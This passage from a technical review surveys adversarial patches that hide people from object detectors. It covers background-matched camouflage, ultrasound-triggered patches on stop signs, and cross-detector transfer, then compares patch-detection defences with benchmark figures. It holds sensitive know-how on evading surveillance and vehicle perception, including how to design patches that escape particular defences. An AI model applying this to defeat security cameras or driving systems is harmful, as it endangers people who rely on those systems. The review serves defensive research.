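| Foil, general pattern | 94.45 | 82.42 | 52.78 |
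| Foil, field pattern | 93.26 | 91.18 | 31.03 |
| Foil, city pattern | 93.68 | 68.57 | 80.43 |
| Switchable device, field pattern | not given | 82.35 | 41.67 |
| Switchable device, city pattern | not given | 68.63 | 56.25 |

A foil pattern made for the right background did much better than the general one, and a pattern made for the wrong background did much worse. Chen and colleagues propose switching patterns to match the background, which helps by about 14 points on each background when done on their device. But a wearer who always switched correctly would reach success rates of 82.35% in the field and 56.25% in the city, almost the same as a single sheet of foil with the general pattern. The device has only 6 by 4 panels, and in their digital tests a grid that coarse was about 7 points weaker than an 8 by 6 grid. Their abstract gives success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches,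 well above any result in their table for the device.

The paper describes the device's intended use as military. The device does not yet choose its own pattern, since the paper lists automatic sensing and control as future work. It was tested on only one person at a time.

### Patches that wait for a signal

An ordinary patch affects every camera that passes, which makes it easier to discover. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) made a patch that does nothing until the attacker aims ultrasound at the camera. Many cameras use a motion sensor to detect shaking and shift the lens or image sensor to compensate. Ultrasound at the right frequency makes the motion sensor register false movement, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a related attack, Poltergeist, that uses the sound without a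 patch.

Zhu and colleagues optimised their patch to make the detector miss the object under the chosen blur but still find it in a sharp picture. They counted an attack as successful only if both happened. In digital tests on driving images, the success rate for hiding was 79.4% against Faster R-CNN, 94.0% against YOLOv3 and 91.9% against YOLOv5. Of the eight kinds of object they tried, people were the hardest to hide. In a test of a version that creates a false object, blur like that from driving at 40 to 60 km/h did not trigger the patch in any of 500 images.

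For the road test, Zhu and colleagues stuck the patch on a stop sign and drove a small autonomous vehicle towards it on a closed road, from about 15 metres away to 1 or 2 metres, with a smartphone as the camera. In the best stretch of 150 consecutive frames (about five seconds at 30 frames per second), the detectors missed the sign in every frame, but this result doesn't cover the whole approach. The sound worked only within about 6 metres, and the attacker needs a camera of the same model to find the right frequency. The team tried placing the sound source on the target car, on a car behind it and at the roadside. The attack is feasible but takes far more preparation than holding up a piece of cardboard.

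Because the patch stays inactive until the sound starts, a check that looks for disappearing objects also has nothing to detect before then.

### When the attacker doesn't have the detector

An intruder rarely knows which detector a camera uses, so the patch has to work on detectors it wasn't made for. In the T-shirt experiments by Xu and colleagues, a pattern made for one of their two detectors hid the wearer from the other in only 10% to 13% of frames, even when applied digitally. They then optimised a single pattern against both detectors, giving more weight to whichever was currently harder to fool. It succeeded in 53% of frames on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns made for each detector alone. This method helps only if the camera's detector is one the attacker trained the pattern on, or is similar to one.

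Transfer has improved since then. T-SEA, a 2023 method, randomly alters the training images, the detector and the patch during optimisation, so that the pattern does not depend on the quirks of one network. Cao and colleagues built on T-SEA, adding the borders around training images and a loss that also reduces how well the best box fits the person. Both methods need only one detector for training. The table shows results for patches made against YOLOv2 and tested on eight detectors, using images from eight datasets that were not used to make the patches. Each figure is the percentage of images in which at least one person had no box touching them.

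| Detector under attack | Random patch | 2019 patch | T-SEA | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 16.4 | 21.9 | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 50.2 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.8 | 31.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.1 | 26.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1 | 25.2 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1 | 31.6 | 26.0 | 47.5 |
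| SSD | 18.2 | 22.2 | 35.2 | 49.5 |

The random patch "succeeds" in about a fifth of images, because a crowd image counts as a success if the detector misses just one person, and any patch covers part of each body. The newest patch beats the random patch by 55 points on the detector it was made for, but by only 13 or 14 on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5. The 2019 patch barely beats the random patch on most of these detectors.

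A patch's success also depends on which detector it was trained on. Cao and colleagues' patches succeeded in 66.0% of images when trained on SSD, an older one-stage detector, and 47.7% when trained on YOLOv2, averaged over the seven driving datasets and the seven detectors not used in training. An attacker who can't identify the target detector can still improve the odds by training on a good substitute.

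Yan and colleagues report stronger transfer on the INRIA photographs. Their text and the header of their results table contradict each other about which detector they trained on and which they attacked. The text's version is more plausible, because under the header's version a patch made for YOLOv2 would work better on almost every other YOLO model than on YOLOv2 itself. By the text's version, the AP of YOLOv9 fell to 6.95% with a patch made for it and to between 14.83% and 25.68% with patches made for other detectors. The AP of Faster R-CNN fell to 28.40% with its own patch and to between 32.21% and 44.25% with the others. The loss from transfer may be small partly because AP also falls when a patch merely breaks up a person's box. In tests by Cao and colleagues, T-SEA patches made for YOLOv2 cut the AP of YOLOv3 to 32.22%, but hid a person completely in only 36% of images.

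Similar detectors share more weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues found that triggered patches transferred between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 in 86% of cases on average, but in only 49% between either of these and Faster R-CNN. In infrared, Chen and colleagues' pattern hid 81.18% of people from YOLOv5 and 85.83% from RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, but 49.54% from the transformer DETR and 23.95% from YOLOv8. A detector's family name is therefore a poor guide to whether a patch will transfer, since YOLOv8 resisted the pattern better than DETR did.

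These transfer results come from image files. If an intruder used a printed patch against an unknown detector, any loss of effectiveness from printing, folds and distance would add to the loss from transfer.

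## What measurable traits show where a patch is?

Optimising a patch gives it traits that software can measure, called signatures. Most hiding patches contain more varied detail than a wall, a road or a plain shirt, differ sharply from their surroundings, and have an unusually strong influence on the detector's output. A defence can search an image for a signature, cover the region that has it, and run the detector again. This works well on garish patches like the 2019 one by Thys and colleagues, but less well on natural-looking ones. Patterned clothes and busy backgrounds can also have these traits.

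### Entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a set of values is. For a block of a greyscale image, p is the share of pixels at each brightness from 0 to 255. The block's entropy is −Σ p log2 p, summed over the brightness values that occur. It is 0 if all pixels are the same, and it can't exceed 8 bits because there are only 256 possible values.

This version ignores how the pixels are arranged. A block with a black left half and a white right half scores 1 bit. A block with the same black and white pixels scattered at random also scores 1 bit, although it looks much more like a patch. Two-dimensional entropy tells them apart by pairing each pixel's brightness, i, with the average brightness of its neighbours, j:

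H = −Σ p(i, j) log2 p(i, j)

Here p(i, j) is the share of the block's pixels that have the pair of values (i, j). With the eight nearest pixels as neighbours, the half-and-half block scores about 1.3 bits and the scattered one about 3.5.

A block of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pairs. In a flat block all the pairs are identical, so p is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If all the pairs differ, each has a share of 1/1,024, and the entropy is log2 1,024 = 10 bits, the maximum for this block size. A smaller block has a lower maximum, so a threshold chosen for one block size doesn't carry over to another.

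Patches probably score high because the optimiser can set each pixel separately and must fit features strong enough to outweigh the rest of the person into a small area. A plain or repetitive surface has few such features. The total variation term in the loss discourages fine speckle but still allows many colours and shapes.

*Jedi* (2023) uses entropy to find patches. According to *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Jedi picks out small high-entropy windows, then reconstructs the shape of the whole patch from them with an autoencoder, a neural network that must be trained for this. It then fills the region in from the surrounding picture. The entropy threshold depends on typical values for both ordinary images and patches, so the defender needs to know something about the patches in advance.

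Jedi was meant to resist realistic-looking patches too, but Jing and colleagues got mixed results when they tested it on eleven patches pasted into the 288 test photographs of INRIA Person. Against two variants of the 2019 patch, Jedi lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) from 78.80% with no defence to 59.76%, and from 62.92% to 48.63%. They attribute the drop to areas of high entropy that aren't part of any patch. A defence that paints over a patterned bag or a leafy background can also remove the people it is meant to help detect.

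Some of Jedi's success may not come from entropy. On photographs of printed patches, Jing and colleagues found cases where Jedi failed to locate the patch but the attack still became weaker. They attribute this to the autoencoder resizing the image. Measuring how much locating the patch contributes would require comparing Jedi with resizing alone.

### Influence on the detector's output

Entropy depends only on the image. Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's decisions, also takes the detector's reaction into account. It works in three steps:

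1. Run the network on the image, and choose a score to explain and a late layer of the network. The layer contains many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing how strongly one kind of feature is present at each place.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how much the score would change with each value in a map, and average these figures over the map. The average is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

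Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 2 and 3, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so this place supports the chosen score. Where the values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which is set to zero.

The Grad-CAM map is coarse because each cell of YOLOv2's final grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a finer map with a value for every pixel. Software makes this second map by carrying the gradient back to the image and dropping negative values along the way.

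SentiNet, a 2018 defence for image classifiers, used Grad-CAM to find patches. It cut out the region that contributed most to the classifier's prediction and pasted it onto other, clean images. If the prediction changed on most of them, the region was probably an adversarial patch. This method doesn't transfer directly to hiding attacks, because the detector makes no prediction for the hidden object that Grad-CAM could explain.

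Liang and colleagues got around this by measuring how much each pixel contributes to the probability of "person", which YOLOv2 computes even for boxes it later discards. In their 2021 preprint, they found that patch pixels often contribute strongly, and that lowering objectness raises this contribution in about half of patch pixels but in few normal ones. Two unrelated gradients would also oppose each other in about half of all pixels, so that proportion shows only that nothing stops the optimiser from increasing the evidence for "person", not that it specifically does so.

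The preprint's signature-based method follows from this finding. It calculates each pixel's contribution to the "person" prediction, paints the top 15% of pixels grey, and runs the detector again. If the grey pixels cover the patch, the patch can no longer lower the objectness score, and the detector can find the person from the remaining pixels. Liang and colleagues report that the method handled 96 of 100 images correctly and took 85 milliseconds per image. With so few images, the true success rate could be from about 90% to 98%.

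The method greys out 15% of the image, which is about 26,000 pixels in an image 416 pixels square, while a patch 48 pixels square covers only 2,304. Most of the grey falls on other things, including the person's body, which also contributes to the "person" score. The method relies on detectors still recognising people who are partly covered, as YOLOv2 mostly did when Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise.

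Liang and colleagues published a rewritten version of the paper in a journal in 2025, with Jiachun Li as first author. Its signature-based method looks for regions with both high entropy and a high Guided Grad-CAM score, and they describe it as "capable of real-time detection". Requiring both traits should reduce mistakes, because a bush has high entropy but does little to suggest a person, while a face strongly suggests a person but usually has less varied texture than a patch. The method could still mistake a boldly patterned shirt for a patch, since the shirt is likely to score high on both.

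### Mismatch with the surroundings

Because a patch doesn't belong to the scene around it, its content is unrelated to its surroundings and its image quality may differ from theirs. Jing and colleagues base their defence, PAD, on these two traits.

They measure the first with mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the entropy of block A, and H(A | B) is the entropy that remains once block B is known. In a natural scene, neighbouring blocks often show the same wall or coat, so knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. PAD moves a window across the image and averages its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right.

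The second measurement relies on JPEG compression, which divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Saving a picture again at its original quality changes little because the amounts are already rounded, but saving it at another quality changes more. A pasted patch may come from a file that was compressed differently, so resaving changes it by a different amount than the rest of the picture. PAD saves the image at several quality settings and measures the squared difference in each pixel.

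PAD adds the two maps with equal weight and keeps the top 20% of values. It then removes isolated specks and fills small holes in the result. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general tool for dividing images into regions, provides exact outlines. PAD paints a region black if the cleaned-up area covers at least half of it. None of these steps involves training on patches.

The table gives AP in per cent from tests by Jing and colleagues. The 2019 patch here is the version optimised on objectness alone, and the figures for natural-looking patches are averages over six patches.

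| Detector and patch | No defence | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 2019 patch | 50.4 | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, natural-looking | 65.2 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| YOLOv3, 2019 patch | 44.1 | 74.2 | 85.8 |
| YOLOv3, natural-looking | 61.5 | 66.7 | 86.0 |
| YOLOv5s, 2019 patch | 28.5 | 43.0 | 84.0 |
| YOLOv5s, natural-looking | 34.8 | 50.0 | 62.9 |

PAD did better than Jedi in every row and changed AP on clean images by less than half a point. But these tests used patches pasted into image files, which is the best case for the compression trait. A printed patch and its surroundings pass through the same lens and the same compression, so they may differ little in quality. On YOLOv8n, with the 2019 patch pasted in, compression alone gave an AP of 86.3% and mutual information alone 78.6%, but Jing and colleagues say that the order reverses for printed patches.

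PAD's physical tests are less informative about hiding. One used APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there. PAD reduced the success rate of these patches to 2.27%. Another used photographs of nine printed hiding patches in five places, keeping 1,100 in which the attacks worked relatively well. PAD beat Jedi on those.

Wang, Ni and colleagues found the opposite in a later test, reported in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026). They filmed a printed 28 by 28 cm patch from 2019 at 1 and 3 metres. At 3 metres, the patch's success rate against YOLOv3 was 23.38% with no defence, 11.22% with PAD and 2.08% with Jedi. Jedi did better than PAD on all five detectors at both distances, which they explain by saying that PAD often covered parts of people's bodies. The two teams used different patches and scenes, so neither result settles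 which defence is better in front of a camera.

### Is mutual information high or low at a patch?

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, also use mutual information, for a defence meant to run on small devices such as those in cameras and vehicles. PatchBlock has three steps:

1. Cut the image into overlapping blocks of about 50 by 50 pixels, and compute each block's mutual information with its neighbours.
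2. Find the outliers with an isolation forest, which splits the data again and again until each value stands alone. Unusual values need fewer splits. PatchBlock chooses the splits for speed, where the original method picks them at random.
3. Simplify the outlying blocks with singular value decomposition, which breaks a block into layers in order of importance. PatchBlock keeps the layers that hold 85% to 90% of the information and drops the rest.

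The third step weakens the patch without blacking it out, so a mistake on a clean region does less damage.

PAD and PatchBlock disagree about whether mutual information is low or high at a patch. Jing and colleagues (PAD) and Wang, Ni and colleagues expect it to be low, because the surroundings reveal nothing about the patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (PatchBlock) found it abnormally high. The formulas that the first two teams printed keep the highest values in the map, which doesn't fit their explanation.

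The likely reason is that the software estimates mutual information from a small number of pixels. Two unrelated 32-by-32 blocks of random noise provide 1,024 pairs of brightness values, but 65,536 different pairs are possible, so almost every pair occurs only once. Knowing a pixel's value in one block therefore narrows its partner in the other to a few values. The calculation gives about 5.6 bits, although the true value is zero. Two flat blocks give exactly zero.

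The estimate is therefore high wherever there is a lot of detail, whether or not neighbouring blocks are related. If that explanation is right, the trait these defences measure is closer to entropy than its name suggests, and busy backgrounds should cause some of the same problems. Larger blocks or fewer brightness levels would make the estimate more accurate.

The evidence that PatchBlock helps detect people is weak. With the 2019 patch, YOLOv4 scored 14.28% on INRIA images without the defence and 92.86% with it. On CASIA, a set of videos of people walking, the score rose from 17.07% to 100%. The undefended scores are labelled accuracy and the defended ones average precision, so they may not measure the same thing. The INRIA figures also match 2 and 13 out of 14, which would fit a very small test, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't give the number of images. They did not test natural-looking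 patches on the person detector.

### Edges, and searching only near people

A small patch hardly affects statistics computed over a whole image, so APEX, the defence by Wang, Ni and colleagues, first runs the detector with a score threshold of 0.1 and crops the image to the boxes it finds. This relies on the patch having pushed the person's score below the usual threshold but not below 0.1. In a preliminary test, YOLOv3 found 96.84% of the people in INRIA and 80.88% of those in COCO at this lower threshold.

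The assumption may not hold for strong patches. In tests by Hu, Kung and colleagues, the 2019 patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to about 2%, so it probably left few boxes even at 0.1. APEX doesn't search where there is no box.

Inside each crop, APEX makes two maps. For the first, it blurs the picture, since blurring weakens natural texture more than the bold shapes of a patch. It then computes mutual information between neighbouring blocks and increases the result where entropy is high:

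heat = E × (1 + 0.5 × H)

E is the mutual information, and H is the entropy of the surrounding 9 by 9 pixels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Places with the highest entropy therefore get 1.5 times their original value.

The second map is meant to show the outline of the patch. APEX calculates the strength and direction of brightness changes at three image sizes and marks places where either shifts abruptly. It averages the two maps, keeps the top 15% of values, and uses SAM to find exact outlines, as PAD does. It accepts a region if the marked pixels cover more than 70% of it. LaMa, a ready-made program, then fills the region with plausible background.

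Wang, Ni and colleagues switched off each map in turn and found that the first map helps locate patches, while the outline map reduces false positives. For the 2019 patch, removing the first map lowered the share of patches located from 82.42% to 61.90%. Removing the outline map raised that share to 93.72%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 5.63% to 23.97%.

Their false positive rate is the share of images containing patches in which the defence marks too much area outside the real patches. It does not measure how often the defence raises false alarms on images without patches.

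The next table shows AP in per cent for YOLOv3 and, in brackets, the percentage of patches each defence located. A patch counts as located if its IoU with the marked region is above 0.5.

| Patch | No defence | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 38.51 | 74.92 (48.18) | 88.23 (68.94) | 90.23 (82.42) |
| Natural-looking, flowers | 15.67 | 51.17 (5.68) | 60.23 (39.98) | 76.84 (62.33) |
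| Infrared, QR code | 18.43 | 38.86 (19.28) | 48.97 (45.37) | 61.52 (66.38) |

APEX's AP is only two points higher than PAD's on the 2019 patch, but 12 to 17 points higher on the other two. The flower patch results show again that a defense can recover the person without locating the patch. Jedi located about one flower patch in eighteen but raised AP from 15.67% to 51.17%. Covering a third of a patch may be enough to disable it, though that doesn't count as locating it, and the resizing may also have helped.

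### Where the traits mislead

Natural-looking patches are the hardest case for every trait. Constraining a patch to resemble a dog or a flower also makes its texture more like that of ordinary objects. All three defences in the last table located a smaller share of the flower patches than of the 2019 patches, and Jedi's share fell by nearly nine-tenths. When Jing and colleagues tested PAD on photographs with natural-looking patches, it recovered much less on YOLOv5s than on YOLOv3, even though it searched for the same patches in the same way. That may be because the patches hid many more people from the undefended YOLOv5s.

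Busy backgrounds cause the opposite mistake, making the defence cover something harmless. Cropping to people helps. Without it, APEX's false positive rate rose from 5.63% to 7.92% for the 2019 patch and from 11.45% to 15.44% for natural-looking patches. But cropping doesn't help when the busy texture is on the person. In the physical tests, most wearers had plain white shirts, and the attack succeeded against APEX between 0.96% and 3.74% of the time, depending on the detector and the distance. The success rate was 3.95% with black clothing, 6.28% with stripes and 6.97% with checks. Wang, Ni and colleagues call the effect limited. The rates are low, but common clothing roughly doubled the number of successful attacks, and even without the defence the patch succeeded less than 30% of the time.

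To test the method's limits, the same team pasted the 2019 patch into abstract paintings of people. APEX reduced the patch's success rate from 71.52% to 17.65% and located 78.41% of the patches, with a false positive rate of 27.52%. In paintings made of mechanical shapes, it tended to mark the faces as patches. In security footage, a crowd in costume or a wall of posters behind a pedestrian might cause similar errors. APEX also failed in very dark images and when the patch had nearly the same shape as the object it was hiding.

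Fixed thresholds are a further weakness. A rule that keeps the top 15% of pixels always keeps something, even in a clean image, so the defence depends on later steps to discard those pixels. The rule also limits how large a patch the defence can cover. In APEX, marked pixels make up about 15% of the crop and must cover more than 70% of a region for it to be accepted. Accepted regions can therefore take up only about 21% of the crop (15 divided by 0.7), apart from small changes when APEX cleans up the map. A plain patch on the chest fits within this limit, but adversarial clothing that fills half of a person's box would stay mostly uncovered.

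In *Saliuitl*, Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) criticise earlier defences for relying heavily on fixed thresholds of this kind. Their method checks whether an image contains a patch before trying to repair the image, and it doesn't assume a particular number or shape of patches.

Defences that need no training on patches still need tuning. Jing and colleagues had to adjust Jedi's settings for some patches because the defaults worked less well. Wang, Ni and colleagues chose APEX's settings by trying 625 combinations, the best of which located 96.73% of patches. In the later tests, APEX located 62% to 82%, so the images used for tuning were probably easier. An attacker can also make a patch that lacks the trait a defence relies on, as Liang and colleagues did for their own Grad-CAM signature.

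### Speed

The slowest of these defences are too slow to check every frame of a video. Only the last three rows of the table can be compared directly, because Wang, Ni and colleagues timed Jedi, PAD and APEX on the same type of GPU, with five detectors and three sets of images. The timings in the other two rows come from the defences' own papers and were measured on different hardware.

| Defence | Main trait | Seconds per image |
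|---|---|---|
| Signature-based method, 2021 | contribution to "person" | 0.085 |
| PatchBlock | outlying mutual information | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Jedi | entropy | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| PAD | mutual information, compression | 4.2 to 6.1 |
| APEX | mutual information, entropy, edges | 6.9 to 9.2 |

The 2021 method takes 85 milliseconds per image, so it can process almost 12 images a second. PatchBlock's times cover a laptop, which takes about a third of a second, and two smaller computers made for robots and vehicles. PatchBlock runs on the main processor while the detector uses the GPU, so it delays the result without taking computing power from the detector. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this feasible for real-time use, but the smallest device needs 1.384 seconds for an INRIA image, long enough for a pedestrian at a normal pace to walk nearly two metres.

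APEX spends most of its time locating the patch and about 30% on repainting. Wang, Ni and colleagues used eight GPUs to process several images at once, which cut the average to 1.21 seconds per image, but each image still takes about seven seconds from start to finish. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time. A guard could wait seven seconds for a suspicious frame if a faster method had already picked it out.

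## Can a trained model find and remove the patch?

Trained neural networks can find and cover most patches. The fastest take less than a tenth of a second per image, while Jedi and PAD take several seconds. How well they work depends on their training data. Some networks are trained on pictures of patches and can miss a patch unlike those in their training set. Others learn what ordinary pictures look like and cover anything that doesn't fit, which sometimes includes harmless parts of the scene.

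### Learning from examples of patches

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Their defence, usually called SAC, blanks out the marked area and passes the image to an unchanged detector. They trained the U-Net on 55,000 images with patches 100 pixels square, which they made by attacking Faster R-CNN.

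They then trained the U-Net further on patches optimised to make it mark the wrong pixels. This step needs no human labels, because the software records where it places each patch. It doesn't involve the object detector either, so the same U-Net can protect any detector.

The U-Net often misses part of a patch, so SAC also completes the shape. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, SAC compares every s by s square in the image with the U-Net's mask and counts the pixels where they differ. It blanks every square whose count is at most a fraction γ of the square's area. As long as the U-Net's errors stay within that limit, the true patch must be among the blanked squares.

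If the patch is 100 pixels square and γ is 0.1, a square may differ from the mask in up to 1,000 pixels. Even if the mask is exactly right, a square shifted sideways by 5 pixels still qualifies, because it differs from the mask in 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000 pixels. SAC would then blank an unnecessary 5-pixel margin around the patch. To avoid this, it starts with a low γ and raises it only if no square qualifies. If none qualifies at the highest value, SAC treats the image as having no patch. The guarantee applies only to the completion step, since nothing ensures that the U-Net's errors are small enough.

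On 1,000 COCO photographs with one such patch each, SAC raised Faster R-CNN's AP, averaged over all classes, from 14.4% to 45.0%. The detector scored 49.0% on clean images, with or without SAC. There is much less evidence from printed patches. On 138 APRICOT photographs, SAC cut the number in which a patch succeeded in creating a particular false object from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%).

In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues also trained a network to mark patch pixels, but they widened the mask by a few pixels to catch the edges and filled the area with the dataset's average colour. They trained the network first on patches that attack only the detector, then on patches that attack the detector and the defence together. Starting with the second kind doesn't work well, because an untrained network gives the attacker's optimiser misleading gradients.

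PatchZero raised Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 from 10.9% to 66.1% against a patch 120 pixels square on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. Xu and colleagues also tested a perfect mask, made from the known position of the patch, which gave 68.8%. The detector scored 76.4% on clean images, so a defence that only covers the patch can't recover about 8 points, because it can't restore what the patch hides. The attack limited how far each pixel could change, so it was weaker than a printed patch could be.

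Ad-YOLO, from 2021, builds the defence into the detector by adding "patch" to the classes that YOLOv2 recognises. It trains the model on pictures of people carrying patches and updates the patches as the model improves. The trained model marks a patch with an ordinary box labelled "patch", which adds very little computing time. It can still confuse classes, however. When Zheng and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO on a patch designed to look like a person to the detector, it labelled the patch "person".

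NAPGuard is a separate detector with "patch" as its only class, which Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *NAPGuard*, designed for natural-looking patches. They trained it on a dataset they call GAP, with 9,266 images of 25 patches, 15 of them natural-looking. They assumed that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail, as earlier research had suggested for adversarial images, and used this in two ways:

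- During training, they gave the network a sharpened copy of each image along with the original, and penalised it when its internal features for the two differed. This was meant to make it rely on detail that a natural look doesn't disguise.
- When NAPGuard is in use, the software blurs regions with a lot of smooth, natural content, so that the remaining detail stands out.

Wu and colleagues report that NAPGuard improved AP for natural-looking patches by 60.24% on average over earlier methods. That figure measures how well NAPGuard finds patches, not how many hidden people the detector then recovers.

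### Learning what ordinary pictures look like

NutNet (2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. NutNet cuts the image into blocks and has the autoencoder rebuild each one. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild only blocks like those in clean pictures, so NutNet treats badly rebuilt blocks as suspect and paints them grey. It therefore doesn't need examples of patches, but an unusual piece of background can also be rebuilt badly. Its main result is an average AP of 76.53% for detecting people when the detector is under attack, measured on the benchmark described below.

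DIFFender uses a diffusion model with one text prompt to find the patch and another to repaint the area. In the same benchmark it reached an average AP of only 56.23%. However, Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of the method because the published code was incomplete, so the original may perform differently.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, use a diffusion model to repaint the whole image instead of looking for the patch first. Their method, DisPatch, works as follows:

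1. Lay a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over the image. Have the diffusion model repaint the white cells using the black ones as context, then repaint the black cells using the white ones. The two results together make a fully repainted image.
2. Measure how much each pixel's colour changed, and smooth these values so that isolated differences matter less.
3. Sort the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes, using a standard clustering method.
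4. Replace the pixels in the second group with their repainted versions, and run the detector on the result.

The model should be able to predict a coat or a wall from its surroundings, but not the arbitrary pattern of a patch. When the checkerboard had 16 cells per side, the model sometimes painted over a whole small object, including a person's head in one example. With 64 cells per side, the checkerboard left too little context, and the AP of YOLOv3 with the 2019 patch fell from 90.3% to 74.7%.

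Because the clustering always produces two groups, DisPatch repaints some pixels even when there is no patch. This does little damage, since the new pixels are plausible content instead of a black or grey area. On clean images, AP rose slightly, from 93.9% to 95.1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that repainting moves pictures closer to COCO, the dataset used to train both the diffusion model and the detectors. A detector trained on other pictures might not improve.

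### Retraining the detector itself

A developer can also train the detector on attacked images until the attacks stop working, which is called adversarial training. This removes the need to locate the patch and doesn't slow the detector down, but training takes much longer. Liu and colleagues needed about 32 hours on ten GPUs for each pass through COCO and made ten passes, which took nearly two weeks.

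Adversarial training gave poor results. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP under attack from a 100-pixel patch only from 14.4% to 18.6%, and lowered its AP on clean images from 49.0% to 40.2%. In the PASCAL VOC test by Xu and colleagues, it raised AP@0.5 under attack from 10.9% to 31.9%, less than half of what PatchZero achieved. PBCAT, a 2025 method, trains the detector on small patches combined with faint changes to the whole image, aiming to resist adversarial clothing as well as single patches.

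### A common test for nine defences

Most of these figures come from the defences' developers, who chose different images, patches and detectors. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues ran nine defences under the same conditions and separately tested two more that have mathematical guarantees.

They used 13 attacks. Eight of these ran against all eleven detectors, giving 88 patches, and the other five added six more. Some of the eight are closely related, since three are versions of T-SEA and two come from the 2022 clothing texture. The others are the 2019 patch, a GAN-generated dog and a dog made with a diffusion model. The detectors were YOLOv2, v3, v4, v5 and v7, SSD, CenterNet, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, its relative Mask R-CNN, and the transformer DDETR. For the hiding attacks, the software pasted a patch onto every labelled person.

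Each of the 94 patches appears in 1,000 images made from the test photographs of INRIA Person and COCO, for a total of 94,000 images. Zheng and colleagues measured AP, attack success rate, time per image and how well each defence's mask overlapped the real patch. Each patch was optimised against the detector under test, so the test is a worst case for the detectors.

The table gives AP for people, in per cent. The lowest AP is each defence's worst result across the combinations of detector and hiding attack in the main comparison. LGS looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and Zmask looks for unusually strong signals inside the detector.

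| Defence | Average AP under attack | Lowest AP | AP on clean images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | not given | 92.70 | none |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
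| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that NutNet protects best, but its average AP is only 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard's. NAPGuard did better on five of the eleven detectors, including YOLOv3, v4, v5 and v7. YOLOv7's AP under attack was slightly lower with NutNet than with no defence (63.66% against 65.14%). NutNet also cut YOLOv7's AP on clean images from 95.58% to 87.20%, so it was probably covering harmless parts of the picture.

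The choice between NutNet and NAPGuard depends on how often attacks are likely. NutNet lowers AP on clean images by about 3.3 points, while NAPGuard barely changes it. If AP could be averaged over all the frames a camera records, NutNet would have the higher average only when at least about 85% of the frames contained a patch. But an attacker who can choose among patches will pick the one that works best, and NutNet's worst result is almost 9 points better than NAPGuard's.

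NAPGuard may also have had an advantage, because its training set, GAP, includes patches from most of the methods used in the benchmark. The photographs in both GAP and the benchmark come from the test images of INRIA Person and COCO. The network may therefore have trained on some of the same scenes, and on patches similar to those it later had to find. NutNet did not have this advantage, at least with the patches.

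Some defences are too slow for live video. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet could process between 14 and 25 images a second, but PAD would need about half a minute per image. Across studies, PAD's time per image ranges from 4 to 6 seconds in the APEX tests to more than a minute in tests by Ma and colleagues. Differences in hardware and settings probably explain much of this variation.

### Why the best locator wasn't the best protector

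NAPGuard's advantage at locating patches and NutNet's advantage at protecting people both vary with the patch. The next table shows, in per cent, the overlap between the marked area and the patch, pooled over all pixels, and the AP after the defence.

| Patch | AP, no defence | NAPGuard overlap | NAPGuard AP | NutNet overlap | NutNet AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 33.89 | 65.18 | 74.36 | 20.80 | 72.32 |
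| T-SEA | 36.57 | 77.18 | 79.21 | 18.05 | 68.03 |
| 2022 clothing texture | 44.41 | 49.23 | 68.20 | 43.79 | 80.16 |
| GAN dog | 73.48 | 10.59 | 81.26 | 38.86 | 80.50 |
| Diffusion dog | 71.23 | 35.01 | 74.01 | 13.04 | 81.32 |

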